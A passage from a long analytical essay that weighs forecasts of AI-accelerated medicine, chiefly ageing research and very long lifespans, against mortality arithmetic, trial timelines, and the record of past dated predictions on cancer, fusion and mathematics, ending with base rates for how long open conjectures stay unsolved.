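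An existing vaccine or cheap pill would have the best chance of meeting his ten-year date because doctors already know much about its safety. If AI identified one in 2027 and a prevention trial began in 2028, two years of recruitment and five of follow-up would bring results in 2035. A new drug would first have to pass Phases I and II, and would probably miss the date unless a blood marker had proved reliable enough to replace the long follow-up.

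## Ageing

Someone who escapes cancer and Alzheimer's disease still ages, and usually dies of something else within a decade or two. Some researchers therefore want to slow or reverse ageing itself. Their forecasts can refer to life expectancy, maximum lifespan or healthspan, and a treatment could improve one of these without changing the others much.

Life expectancy is an average. In *Escape Velocity* (2004), the ageing theorist Aubrey de Grey explains that demographers usually calculate it by assuming that people will face this year's death rates at every age. It is therefore not a forecast for a baby born today, because that baby will benefit from later medicine. Maximum lifespan is the greatest age anyone has reached, which is still Jeanne Calment's 122 years. In Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits—for now* (2024), the biologist William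 Mair notes that life expectancy has risen in long-lived countries since 1990 but maximum lifespan has not.

### The Gompertz law

In 1825 the British actuary Benjamin Gompertz discovered that adult death rates rise by a roughly constant percentage with each year of age. If m is the yearly death rate at age x,

m(x) = α × e^(βx)

*A unifying theory of aging and mortality* fits this formula to US men in 2010–2019 and gets α = 0.000058 and β = 0.085. With these values, the death rate doubles about every 8.2 years (ln 2 / 0.085), rising from about 0.17% a year at age 40 to about 5.2% at age 80.

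Halving the death rate at every age would therefore give a 70-year-old the death rate of a 62-year-old and add about eight years to life expectancy. More generally, dividing all death rates by k adds about (ln k) / β years.

| Change in the death rate at every age | Years added to life expectancy |
|---|---|
| 8% lower | 1 |
| 20% lower | 2.6 |
| Halved | 8 |
| 90% lower | 27 |
| Divided by about 400 | 70 |

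The last row shows what it would take to raise life expectancy from 80 to 150. An 80-year-old would then have about the same chance of dying within the year as a ten-year-old American has today.

The 400-fold figure assumes that death rates keep doubling at ages few or no people have reached. Some researchers think they level off after about 105. If so, a cut of about 30-fold might be enough. *Late-life mortality is underestimated because of data errors* attributes much of the apparent levelling to bad records, such as wrongly reported ages. The question is hard to settle because so few people live that long.

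The second row shows why curing one disease adds so little to life expectancy. Cancer causes about 600,000 of the roughly three million US deaths each year, so eliminating it would lower the death rate by about 20% and add 2.6 years. The one person in five who would have died of cancer would gain about 13 years on average. They would not gain more because a person saved from cancer at 80 would soon face high risks of dying from other causes. *Hacking Aging* points out that the risks of diseases such as cancer and stroke double with age about as fast as the death rate does.

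### The case for very long lives

Amodei's argument for a 150-year lifespan relies mainly on the twentieth-century trend. He thinks smooth trends in complex systems always come from adding up very different components, so science would probably find new methods to continue this one. He also writes that drugs already extend the maximum lifespan of rats by 25–50%, and that some turtles live 200 years. At Davos in January 2025, he called doubling the human lifespan "not at all crazy" and said AI might achieve it in five to ten years, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Sees AI-Powered Advances Doubling Human Lifespans*.

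Dividing death rates by 400 in ten years would mean cutting them by 45% every year. The turtles show that an animal can live for 200 years, but they inherit bodies that age slowly, whereas a drug would have to change how an adult human ages.

De Grey argued that a steady fall in death rates could greatly extend lives without any single treatment adding 70 years. An adult's death rate rises by about 9% with each year of age. If medicine lowered the death rate at every age by about 8% a year, people's risk of dying would stay level as they got older. With faster progress, their remaining life expectancy would rise as they aged. De Grey, who put the necessary fall at about 10% a year, called this "actuarial escape velocity", but most people now call it longevity escape velocity.

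He argued that a first generation of treatments that added 30% to healthy life would give people about 20 more years, during which scientists could develop a second generation. If that continued, the first person to reach 1,000 would probably be only five to ten years younger than the first to reach 150.

In 2004 de Grey thought that effective treatments for people were at least 25 years away, or 2029 at the earliest, and possibly 100. He expected faster progress in mice. If the field got perhaps $100 million a year, he saw a high probability that within ten years scientists could triple the remaining lifespan of mice already two thirds of the way through their normal lives. Nobody did this, but the field also didn't get that much money for it. The futurist Ray Kurzweil said in 2024 that people could expect to reach escape velocity in the early 2030s.

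The arithmetic of escape velocity is sound, but it requires progress to continue for decades at several times the usual rate. Later treatments would also have to repair damage that appears only at ages nobody has yet reached, and researchers could not study that damage until people lived that long.

### The debate over slowing gains

S. Jay Olshansky of the University of Illinois Chicago has argued since 1990 that life expectancy is unlikely to exceed about 85. In 2024 he and three colleagues published a test of that view in *Nature Aging*. They examined death rates from 1990 to 2019 in Hong Kong, the United States and the eight longest-lived countries, according to Scientific American's *Human Longevity May Have Reached its Upper Limit*. Gains in life expectancy slowed in all of these places except South Korea and Hong Kong.

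The longest-lived populations gained an average of 6.5 years of life expectancy over the period studied, according to UIC Today's *Despite medical advances, life expectancy gains are slowing*. That is about 0.22 years per year, below the 0.3 that the researchers call radical life extension. *Have We Maxed Out on Life Expectancy Gains?* reports that at current death rates only 5.1% of girls and 1.8% of boys in these populations would reach 100. Further gains are getting harder, partly because deaths in long-lived populations are increasingly concentrated in extreme old age, when the risk of dying climbs very steeply. Raising women's life expectancy from 88 to 89 would take a 20.3% cut in death rates, and raising men's from 82 to 83 would take a 9.5% cut.

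Most critics accepted the paper's data but objected to its title, which calls radical life extension in this century "implausible". De Grey complained that the paper shows that large gains would require breakthroughs against ageing, but gives no reason to think such breakthroughs are implausible. The authors largely concede this, and Olshansky calls the limit "a glass ceiling, not a brick wall". Since 2000 he has had a bet with the biologist Steven Austad, who thinks the first person to reach 150 was already alive that year. Both agree that reaching 150 would take a breakthrough in treating ageing.

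Other demographers doubt that a biological limit explains the slowdown. In *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity*, Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues (2026) studied 450 regions of western Europe. If people were approaching a limit, gains in life expectancy should have slowed most in the longest-lived regions, but they slowed less there than elsewhere.

| Regions | Men's yearly gain, 1990s → 2010s | Women's yearly gain, 1990s → 2010s |
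|---|---|---|
| Top tenth for life expectancy | 90 → 77 days | 60 → 44 days |
| Bottom tenth | 129 → 59 days | 94 → 39 days |

The slowdown was strongly associated with deaths between ages 55 and 74, many of which better prevention could presumably avoid. Women's gains in the leading regions fell by about a quarter, so Bonnet and colleagues overstate women's progress when they call the gains there "remarkably stable". Even at the fastest recent pace in the record-holding region, 96 days a year for men, adding 70 years of life would take about 266 years.

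A 2025 study of people grouped by year of birth found that the pace of improvement in life expectancy had fallen by 37% to 52%. Over half of that slowdown came from trends in deaths before age five, according to HealthDay's *Pace of Improvement in Life Expectancy Has Declined*. Rich countries have already prevented nearly all the child deaths they can, so they can't repeat the gains that contributed most to doubling life expectancy in the last century. This seriously weakens Amodei's appeal to the trend, but it isn't evidence against new treatments for ageing, because nobody used any during the years these studies cover.

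### Rapamycin and senolytics

Rapamycin, which doctors give to transplant patients to prevent rejection, has some of the best evidence in animals for extending lifespan. It blocks mTOR, a protein that makes cells grow when food is plentiful. In 2009 a US government programme reported giving it to 600-day-old mice, roughly equivalent to 60-year-old people, in three laboratories at once. The age by which 90% of the mice had died rose by 14% in females and 9% in males. In later work, higher doses started at a younger age raised median lifespan by about a quarter.

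A quarter of a lifetime is only several months for a mouse and about 20 years for a human, but people may gain much less than 20 years. De Grey himself argued that eating less, which acts on some of the same cell machinery, adds a similar amount of time in long-lived and short-lived species.

Trials in people have been short and mostly disappointing. In the PEARL trial, 114 healthy older adults completed 48 weeks on a placebo or weekly rapamycin. The drug did not significantly reduce abdominal fat, the main measure, though women on the higher dose gained lean tissue. In a 2019 Phase III trial, another drug that blocks mTOR failed to prevent respiratory illness in older people.

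Senolytics kill senescent cells, which have stopped dividing but release substances that inflame nearby tissue. In a 2018 study, old mice given the senolytics dasatinib and quercetin lived 36% longer after treatment began than untreated mice. In people, a senolytic injection for arthritic knees worked no better than a placebo in a 2020 Phase II trial. In a later trial of 60 older women, dasatinib and quercetin did not reduce a marker of bone loss. These trials tested particular diseases and tissues, so a senolytic could still slow ageing elsewhere in the body, but the mouse results have not yet been reproduced in people.

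### Partial reprogramming

In 2006 Shinya Yamanaka showed that switching on four genes can turn an adult cell back into something like an embryonic stem cell. Partial reprogramming stops the process early, so a nerve cell, for example, regains some features of youth but remains a nerve cell. In 2020 researchers at Harvard reported that three of the four genes helped damaged optic nerves regrow in mice and restored some lost vision. In 2024 the company Rejuvenate Bio reported that the same three genes extended the remaining life of very old mice from about 9 weeks to 18.

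The first person received such a treatment in April 2026. National Geographic's *Are We on the Brink of Ending Aging?* (2026) describes how a doctor in California injected ER-100, made by Life Biosciences, into the left eye of a man in his early seventies with advanced glaucoma. A virus carries the three genes into the nerve cells that connect the eye to the brain. The genes are active only while the patient takes the antibiotic doxycycline, so doctors can turn them off.

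The Phase I trial will treat about 12 people and may last five years. Life Biosciences (2026) will measure vision as well as safety. The greatest fear is that reprogramming will make some cells cancerous. In Scientific American's *World-first*, the ageing researcher Matt Kaeberlein says "the potential for catastrophic side effects is high", and that the eye is probably a good place to start because harm there is less likely to be fatal. Better eyesight would be an important result, but it would not show that the treatment can rejuvenate a whole body or extend life. The company says it is not attempting whole-body rejuvenation for now.

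### What AI does in this work

The genes used in reprogramming carry the instructions for transcription factors, proteins that switch other genes on and off. Yamanaka's four factors are one possible set. NewLimit's *May // June 2025* (2025) estimates that there are about 10¹⁶ combinations that might make a cell younger. The company had tested just over 3,000 of them by late 2025, or about one in three trillion.

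NewLimit uses an AI system called Ambrosia to decide which combinations to test next. According to NewLimit's *In silico design of reprogramming payloads*, the system learns from experiments on each factor alone and on some combinations, then predicts the effects of untested combinations. Scientists try the most promising ones on old cells and add the results to the system's training data. NewLimit's *January // February 2026 Progress Update* reports that the company's AI has doubled the rate of discovery. Longevity.Technology's *NewLimit ‘close’ to clinic-ready epigenetic reprogramming therapy* reports that the company has found more than 20 combinations that restore youthful features in old liver cells, and plans its first human trials for 2027.

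AI can also redesign the factors. In 2025 OpenAI and Retro Biosciences, a longevity company in which Altman has invested, reported that a specialised model had produced new versions of two Yamanaka factors. In laboratory cells, the new versions raised markers of reprogramming more than 50-fold compared with the natural ones.

These problems suit AI because there are a huge number of possible designs and researchers can test them quickly in cells. But these tests show only whether the cells look or behave younger. Doubling the rate at which NewLimit finds candidates will not shorten the trials needed to learn whether any of them extends life.

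### Why proof is slow

How long a trial takes depends on whether the treatment reverses ageing or slows it. Suppose 4% of healthy 70-year-olds die or develop a first major disease each year. A treatment that immediately made people eight years younger would halve that rate. A trial would need about 65 such events, by the formula used earlier for hip fractures, and could expect that many in three years with 720 participants.

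A drug that halved the speed of ageing from age 70 would lower the death rate gradually. After one year, the treated group would have aged six months less than the placebo group, and its death rate would be about 4% lower. After five years, it would be 19% lower. The reduction would average about 10% over the five years, so the trial would need some 2,800 events and nearly 15,000 people. Such a drug could give a 70-year-old several more years of life, but testing it would take about 20 times as many people as testing the treatment that made people eight years younger at once.

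Even then, nobody would know whether the benefit lasted for decades. Amodei concedes in a footnote that scientists might double the human lifespan within the five to ten years he considers, but not be able to tell that they had. Regulators don't normally treat ageing as a disease, which is one reason companies test their treatments on glaucoma or liver disease first. American researchers proposed TAME, a six-year trial of the diabetes drug metformin in 3,000 older people, partly to establish a way of testing drugs against ageing. A decade later the trial had not begun, largely for lack of money.

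### Ageing clocks as surrogate endpoints

An ageing clock is a statistical model that estimates a person's "biological age" from blood proteins, chemical marks on DNA or other measurements. Researchers train some clocks to predict a person's age in years and others to predict illness or death. A reliable clock could show within months whether a treatment was working. But *The Gompertz Law emerges naturally from the inter-dependencies between sub-components* notes that biological age has no precise, generally accepted definition, so two clocks may measure different things.

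Ageing clocks gave conflicting results in CALERIE, a two-year US trial that randomly assigned 220 healthy adults to eat less or to eat as usual. One clock indicated that those eating less were ageing 2–3% more slowly, while two others showed no change. Researchers can't tell which clock was right without knowing who will live longer.

Rentosertib, the AI-designed lung drug, produced a more consistent result. Garth (2026), in *Rentosertib puts aging clocks to the clinical test*, reports that researchers measured 2,841 proteins in blood samples from 42 participants in the drug's Phase IIa trial and applied six independently built clocks. All six pointed towards a younger biological age. This is encouraging because Insilico chose the drug's target partly for its links to ageing. But lung disease can itself make a patient's blood look older, so the drug may only have treated the disease. The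 researchers acknowledge that they can't yet tell whether it also affected ageing. Giving it to healthy older people would be a better test.

Clocks are therefore useful for choosing which treatments to study further, but they can't yet replace deaths and diseases as the endpoint of a final trial. As with bone density, researchers would need to show across many trials that treatments which improve the clock also reduce deaths and diseases. They could start with stored blood from completed trials of blood-pressure and cholesterol drugs, some of which reduced deaths, and check whether the clocks would have predicted those reductions. A clock that passed this test would still need testing on a treatment that slows ageing itself, and no such treatment has yet been proven in people.

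## How past predictions of breakthroughs turned out

Scientists and governments were promising breakthroughs by particular dates long before modern AI, and many of those dates have passed. Most collections of old predictions consist of famous ones, which may not be typical. One better collection comes from medicine, where researchers selected promises based on what scientists had written at the time and then checked what became of each one.

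### What became of 101 promising discoveries

*Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications* (Contopoulos-Ioannidis, Ntzani and Ioannidis, 2003) identified 101 articles, published in six leading journals from 1979 to 1983, that clearly promised a new way to treat or prevent disease. By October 2002, 27 had led to a published randomised trial, and 19 of these to a trial with a favourable result. Five had led to a licensed use, and only one of the five was in wide use. About one in four of the ideas that had succeeded in at least one trial therefore reached licensed use.

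Ideas that had produced no published human study within 10 to 12 years rarely produced one later. Ideas with an author from industry reached human studies about eight times faster (95% interval, 3 to 19). Companies may have sped up the work, or they may have joined the most promising projects.

Some of the failures may come from poor choices about what to test. *Evolution and Translation of Research Findings* (Ioannidis, 2006) describes a review of 1,026 experimental stroke treatments. The treatments researchers went on to test in people had worked no better in animals than the ones they dropped. AI could plausibly help researchers choose better, but only if results in animals help predict results in people.

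A 2008 follow-up in *Science* worked backward from treatments that very highly cited studies had reported to be effective (quoted in Respectful Insolence's *The life cycle of translational research*, 2008). Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues looked for the first paper or patent describing each treatment. The median gap between that first description and the highly cited study was 24 years, and the middle half of the gaps ran from 14 to 44 years.

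Later papers, such as *Identifying translational science within the triangle of biomedicine* (Weber, 2013), cite the 24-year figure as the time a discovery takes to reach a major human study. This is slightly misleading because the sample contains only treatments that got that far, so it can't be used to estimate the chance of getting there. The sample also includes old remedies such as vitamin E, which had been available for decades before studies claimed large benefits that later research contradicted. The median was 44 years for treatments whose benefits later studies contradicted or found to be smaller, and 17 years for the rest.

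Seventeen years is probably the better guide for a new treatment that works, but the delay varies widely. It took 41 years to get from the discovery of the Philadelphia chromosome to the approval of imatinib, but only 11 from the first use of CRISPR as a gene-editing tool in 2012 to the first approved CRISPR therapy. Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011), in *The Answer Is 17 Years, What Is the Question*, reviewed 23 studies of such delays and found that few had measured the same thing.

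### Dated goals and their results

| Goal or forecast | Made | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Congress: the "conquest of cancer" | 1970 | 1976 | Missed; the death rate rose until 1991 |
| US National Cancer Institute: eliminate suffering and death from cancer | 2003 | 2015 | Missed; about 596,000 Americans died of cancer in 2015 |
| US government: prevent and effectively treat Alzheimer's disease | 2012 | 2025 | Missed; two drugs slow the early disease and none prevents it |
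| Homi Bhabha, head of India's atomic energy commission: electricity from fusion | 1955 | About 1975 | Missed |
| David Rose, a US fusion researcher: fusion power on the grid | 1968 | 1993–2003 | Missed |
| Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, AI pioneers: a computer proves an important new theorem | 1958 | 1968 | 28 to 58 years late, depending on what counts as important |
| President Kennedy: land a man on the Moon | 1961 | End of 1969 | Met in July 1969 |
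| World Health Organization: eradicate smallpox | 1967 | End of 1976 | Ten months late |
| Human Genome Project: read the human genome | 1990 | 2005 | Met in April 2003 |

Some of these predictions were goals rather than forecasts. People often set ambitious goals to raise money or attract talent, and may privately expect to miss them. A missed goal is therefore weaker evidence of bad judgment than a wrong forecast, though the public usually takes both as promises.

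### Two campaigns against cancer

In December 1969, a group founded by the philanthropist Mary Lasker ran a full-page advertisement in the *Washington Post* that read "Mr. Nixon: You can cure cancer", as KFF Health News' *The War on Cancer at 50* recounts. The following September, members of Congress voted unanimously for a national crusade to conquer cancer by 1976. They chose the year to mark the country's 200th anniversary, as McKenzie (1971) explains in *Federal Support of Cancer Research*, a briefing for Congress, and did not base it on a scientific estimate.

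A panel of 26 consultants then proposed a new agency modelled on NASA. According to Rettig's history *Cancer Crusade* (1977), the panel wanted to raise the yearly research budget from $230 million to as much as $1 billion by 1976. It called for success "at the earliest possible time" but gave no date. Many scientists objected. The biologist Sol Spiegelman compared the plan to trying to reach the Moon without knowing Newton's laws. The National Library of Medicine's *Cancer Wars* reports that James Shannon, a former head of the National Institutes of Health, complained of policy made by "uncritical zealots". President Nixon signed a compromise version into law in December 1971. By about 1978 critics were calling the war on cancer a "medical Vietnam", a historian says in Central Florida Public Media's *50 years ago this week, President Nixon signed the National Cancer Act* (2021).

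The campaigners also misjudged where progress would come from. McKenzie reports that most of the institute's extra money for 1971 went to the search for viruses that cause human cancer. That search did help prevent cancer, but only decades later and for a minority of cancers. Its most notable result was the 2006 vaccine against the virus that causes most cervical cancer. The panel itself had estimated that ending smoking would prevent 15% of cancer deaths, and the decline in smoking later saved far more lives than any new drug.

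Andrew von Eschenbach, the director of the National Cancer Institute, set the 2015 goal in 2003. In Miller's *2015* (2003), an interview that the institute published, he said he expected doctors to eliminate some cancers and control the others, so that patients lived with cancer instead of dying from it. He argued that knowledge was growing exponentially, like a penny that doubles every day and is worth over $5 million by day 30. His evidence was that the number of research papers on cancer had risen from about 130,000 in 1971 to almost 1.5 million.

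That is a doubling about every nine years. Over the same period the US death rate from cancer had hardly changed, so the growth in papers did not show how many more lives were being saved. He also listed artificial intelligence among the technologies that made this time different.

In The Cancer Letter's *Von Eschenbach Presents His "2015 Goal" As Logical Progression Of Cancer Program* (2003), the editors pressed von Eschenbach on which treatments would achieve his goal. He replied that prevention and early detection had already been shown to work in principle, and that he only had to "get more of them". Of the examples he gave, CT scans of heavy smokers did turn out to reduce lung cancer deaths, but vitamin E and selenium did not prevent prostate cancer, and vitamin E slightly increased the risk of it. A blood test for ovarian cancer that he called tremendously exciting never reached routine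 use.

The Cancer Letter (2005) reported that the institute was by then measuring its progress by survival rates instead of the death rate, which is more reliable. Paul Nurse, a Nobel laureate, warned that the pledge would make scientists lose the public's trust (The Cancer Letter, *Nobelist Paul Nurse*). President Biden's 2022 goal, to halve the death rate in 25 years, was more modest (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2022). Even that goal requires the rate to fall by about 2.7% a year, twice the average since 1991.

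### The Alzheimer's goal for 2025

The US health department (HHS) concedes in its *National Plan to Address Alzheimer's Disease* (2025) that Alzheimer's is "not yet entirely preventable or treatable". The plan words the goal in two ways, as preventing *and* effectively treating the disease, and as preventing *or* effectively treating it. Someone who accepts the second version and considers lecanemab an effective treatment could say that the government met its goal.

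Yearly federal research funding for Alzheimer's and related dementias rose from $448 million in 2011 to $3.9 billion in 2024 (GAO, *National Alzheimer's Project*, 2026), so a lack of money was not the obvious problem. GAO, the government's auditor, criticised HHS for not setting measurable near-term goals for the project as a whole. HHS had published targets and dates for some of its activities, but stopped in 2020 because compiling them was too much work. Draft recommendations that HHS (2026) posted in July set a five-year target for achieving accurate diagnosis, prevention and treatment.

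### Fusion's receding date

Bhabha made his forecast at a United Nations conference in 1955. When a journalist at the next conference asked how much longer fusion would take, he answered "twenty minus two", according to Modern Power Systems. A 1960 report predicted about 250 fusion plants in Europe within 20 years, according to *History of Prime Movers and Future Implications* (2021). Rose was more cautious in 1968, saying that full-scale development could begin within five years and that grid power might take another 20 to 30, according to Science News' *50 years on, nuclear fusion still hasn’t delivered clean energy*.

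Takeda, Keeley and Managi (2023), in *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy*, collected 45 publications from 1985 to 2022 that estimated how far away fusion was. They fitted a curve to the estimates for a first demonstration plant. Adding each estimate to the year it counts from gives the date researchers expected.

| Year | Years away | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 19.3 | 2012 |
| 2003 | 28.3 | 2031 |
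| 2013 | 27.8 | 2041 |
| 2023 | 17.8 | 2041 |

On these figures, the predicted date for fusion stopped receding in the past decade, but the data are poor. Takeda and colleagues counted jokes as estimates, including one writer's remark that fusion had been 50 years away since he was a boy. A straight line fitted to the estimates shows no statistically significant trend.

Some defenders of fusion blame a lack of money. A 1976 US plan said that fusion would never arrive if funding stayed below a certain level, and *History of Prime Movers and Future Implications* argues that actual funding did stay below it. The absence of fusion power is consistent with this conditional forecast but doesn't confirm it, because nobody has tested whether larger budgets would have worked.

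Private companies have missed dates too. Manheimer (2024), in *Fusion It is time to color outside the lines*, notes that Helion predicted scientific break-even by 2017, Tri Alpha predicted a commercial reactor between 2015 and 2020, and Lockheed predicted in 2014 that it would have a small prototype within five years. The inventor Danny Hillis came close with his 2010 bet on a fusion breakthrough by the end of 2020. The National Ignition Facility achieved ignition two years after that deadline, as the Long Now Foundation's *A fusion breakthrough, a lesson on the pace of progress* points out.

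A technology can still work after many predicted dates have passed. A plasma physicist writes in Physics Today's *Fusion power's future* that people used to tell fusion's "30 years away" joke about electric rocket engines, which now propel hundreds of spacecraft.

### Forecasts about mathematics

Simon and Newell had some reason for optimism in 1958. Their program, the Logic Theorist, had already proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in chapter 2 of *Principia Mathematica*. But these were easy theorems with known proofs, and the number of possible sequences of steps to search grows exponentially as proofs get longer.

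In 1996 a program called EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since the 1930s. Whether that theorem was "important" is debatable, but the results of 2026 clearly were. Simon and Newell therefore correctly predicted what computers would do, but expected it decades too early. They also predicted that a computer would beat the world chess champion within ten years, which didn't happen until 1997.

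In a lecture in about 1920, David Hilbert, the leading mathematician of his day, predicted how long three open problems would last. Carl Ludwig Siegel, who was in the audience, later recalled that Hilbert expected to live to see a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Hilbert thought the youngest people present might live to see a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but that nobody in the room would see a proof that 2^√2 is transcendental, meaning that it does not solve any polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients.

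The three problems were solved in exactly the reverse of the order Hilbert predicted. Rodion Kuzmin settled the question about 2^√2 in 1930, while Hilbert was still alive, by extending a method that Alexander Gelfond had published the year before. Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem in 1994, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis came in 2026. One ranking of three problems is weak evidence, since a random order would be exactly reversed one time in six. But the case illustrates why such rankings are hard, because even Hilbert, who could see how far existing methods reached, could not foresee which new method somebody was about to invent.

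### What set the successes apart

In a speech quoted in *National Cancer Act of 1971*, Nixon asked for the same kind of effort against cancer that "split the atom and took man to the moon". But cancer was a very different problem from the Moon landing. When Kennedy set his goal in 1961, people had already flown in space and engineers knew the physics of getting to the Moon. They still had very hard problems to solve, but they could test each rocket, engine and spacecraft and find out within days whether it worked.

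The Human Genome Project also started with a working method for reading DNA, which Frederick Sanger had published in 1977. The project mainly had to make the method cheaper and use it to read about three billion letters. Laboratories could divide up the chromosomes and count the letters they had finished. The smallpox campaign started with an effective vaccine that doctors had used for over 150 years, and had to deliver it and track down the remaining cases.

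All three projects began after someone had made the essential discovery, and their leaders could measure how much work was left. The cancer and Alzheimer's campaigns still needed such a discovery. Fusion falls in between, because the physics was largely known but researchers kept finding new ways that plasma loses heat.

Whether the Human Genome Project succeeded depends on the definition of success. The 2003 version covered about 92% of the genome, and scientists filled the last gaps only in 2022. The promised medical benefits have taken longer. When President Clinton announced the first draft in 2000, he said it was conceivable that "our children's children" would know cancer only as a constellation of stars.

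### Scoring long-range forecasts

A few researchers have scored whole lists of forecasts, including forgotten ones. Since 1971 the Japanese government has regularly run Delphi surveys, in which experts estimate when technologies will arrive, see each other's answers and then revise their own. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they thought very likely by 2000, and Richard Albright had a panel score the list in 2002. In 2022 Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin scored predictions by three science fiction writers.

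| Forecasts | Number | Judged right | Treatment of vague or partial cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Japanese Delphi survey | 644 topics surveyed | Under a third fully, about two thirds at least partly, after some 20 years | "Partly realised" was a separate category |
| Kahn and Wiener | 100 | Just under half | Panel members used their own judgment |
| Isaac Asimov | 66 | 23 of 52 (44%) | Left out 14 ambiguous cases and near misses |
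| Arthur C. Clarke | 325 | 129 of 277 (47%) | Left out 48 |
| Robert Heinlein | 61 | 13 of 54 (24%) | Left out 7 |

Counting ambiguous predictions as failures would lower Clarke's score from 47% to 40% and Asimov's from 44% to 35%. The programmer Dan Luu, who graded several well-known futurists more strictly, scored most of them at about 10% or lower.

Ray Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 received very different scores from different judges. Kurzweil scored 147 of them himself and found 86% correct or essentially correct. Volunteers organised by the researcher Stuart Armstrong divided the same material into 172 predictions and judged about 42% true or weakly true. Volunteers judged more than half of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 plainly false.

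Forecasts about information technology have been the most accurate. In Albright's study, about 80% of those on computers and communications came true, compared with fewer than half in every other field. Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti found the same pattern in military forecasts from the 1990s about the year 2020. They used several graded measures instead of a single hit rate and rated the forecasts as quite accurate overall. Forecasts about gathering and processing information scored much higher than those about physical effects, such as weapons. Albright attributes computing's better record to steady trends in cost and performance that forecasters could extend. Biology has had few such trends in the outcomes patients care about.

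In another study, from 2013, Shannon Fye and colleagues recorded how much interpretation each technology forecast needed before anyone could score it. Experts were relatively good at predicting whether something would happen, while extrapolating from data was better for predicting when. Forecasts were about as likely to be too late as too early, so the history of cancer and fusion, where nearly all the famous errors were too optimistic, may not be typical.

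None of these hit rates applies directly to a new claim. Forecasters can raise their hit rate by predicting easy things. Few of the old forecasts came with a probability, so nobody can tell whether the forecasters were overconfident.

### Recurring errors

Forecasters have often measured effort instead of results. Von Eschenbach counted papers, and the campaigners of 1970 counted dollars. Others, such as Simon and Newell, assumed that an early success would extend to much harder cases. In medicine, people have also tended to overlook the steps after a discovery, where most ideas fail, as the 101 papers show.

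Many deadlines are also suspiciously convenient. Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive and found that over a third put it roughly 15 to 25 years ahead, whenever the prediction was made. A date in that range is close enough to interest an audience, but the forecaster may have retired by the time it arrives. The 2015 cancer goal and the 2025 Alzheimer's goal each allowed 12 or 13 years, and Amodei's promise to investors allows slightly less than ten.

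He would answer that powerful AI makes the old record irrelevant, and the mathematical results of 2026 give him better evidence than his predecessors had. But his predecessors also believed that something new had made a breakthrough more likely. In 1970 they pointed to progress against leukaemia and the search for cancer viruses, and in 2003 to genetics and computing. A new development can justify forecasting faster progress than the historical rate, but the forecaster needs to show that it speeds up the slowest step.

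Experts can also be too pessimistic. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who had written one of the best Go programs, guessed that a computer might need another ten years to beat a top player without a handicap. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol less than two years later. As with Hilbert's 2^√2, a new method made the rate of past progress a poor guide.

### Which predictions people remember

People remember predictions that were strikingly right or wrong and forget the cautious ones. Kennedy's promise of a Moon landing is famous because NASA kept it. Failed fusion forecasts are famous partly because people joke about them, and repeating the joke makes it seem as if more experts made the same forecast. People also misremember who made a prediction. The 1976 date for a cancer cure came from Congress, but it is easy to blame Nixon, whose 1971 speech gave no date.

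People who collect old predictions are often arguing for a position. Rafelski and Steinmetz (2026), in *Science of Nuclear Fusion*, write that magnetic fusion has been "20 years away" from break-even for over half a century, but they favour rival approaches to fusion. Manheimer expects all the private fusion companies to fail, and his list contains only dates they missed. A fair record would also include the dates they met. In 2018, for example, Commonwealth Fusion Systems gave itself three years to build and test a new kind of powerful magnet, and succeeded in September 2021.

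## Turning base rates into probabilities

Open problems in mathematics are easier to count than old predictions. They usually have a known starting date and, if someone has solved them, a known end date, so a forecaster can estimate how often such problems are solved and turn that rate into a probability. Collections of old predictions can't supply a good base rate, because nobody knows how many forgotten predictions they leave out.

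### How long conjectures stay open

In 2014 AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia and recorded when mathematicians proposed and resolved them. The project rechecked the list in 2020 and marked any conjecture whose status had changed (Bergal, 2020, *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*).

Averaging the waiting times of only the solved conjectures would make the typical wait look too short, because it ignores the ones still open. Survival analysis avoids this by counting each open conjecture as having lasted at least until today, just as medical researchers count patients still alive at the end of a study as having survived at least that long.

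AI Impacts used a standard version called the Kaplan–Meier method. Suppose there are five conjectures. Mathematicians solved one after 20 years and another after 60, and the other three are still open at ages 40, 100 and 100. After 20 years, four of the five, or 80%, are still open. The 40-year-old conjecture drops out of the calculation at 40, because nobody knows how much longer it will last. After 60 years, two of the remaining three are still open, so the estimated share falls to 80% × 2/3, or 53%. The two solved conjectures took 40 years on average, but by this method's estimate, over half of such conjectures are still open after 60.

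For the real list, the share still open after t years is close to

S(t) = 2^(−t/117)

so the half-life is 117 years. A curve of this shape implies a constant hazard rate, meaning that a conjecture that has been open for 150 years is as likely to fall next year as one posed last week.

### From a half-life to a probability

The hazard rate is

λ = ln 2 / 117 ≈ 0.0059

or about 0.6% a year. If n problems are open for t years and fall independently, the chance that at least one of them falls is

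1 − e^(−λnt)

This gives a single conjecture about a 6% chance of being solved within ten years. With six conjectures, the chance that at least one is solved in that time is about 30%, slightly less than six times as much because more than one may be solved.

These figures are less certain than the curve makes them look. Bergal points out that people may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if somebody solved it, which would make the estimated rate too high. But conjectures often become famous because they are hard, so the rate may be too low for ordinary ones. This second bias matters less when forecasting famous problems.

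*On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures* (Hisano and Sornette, 2012) also started from Wikipedia and found dates for 144 conjectures, 60 of them solved. Its best estimate was a solution rate of 1% a year, which would raise the chance for six conjectures over ten years from 30% to 45%. Hisano and Sornette had little confidence in this estimate. The number of new conjectures had grown by about 2% a year, roughly as fast as the world's population, and the list seemed to be missing many problems solved within a few decades. Several differently shaped curves fitted the data about equally well.

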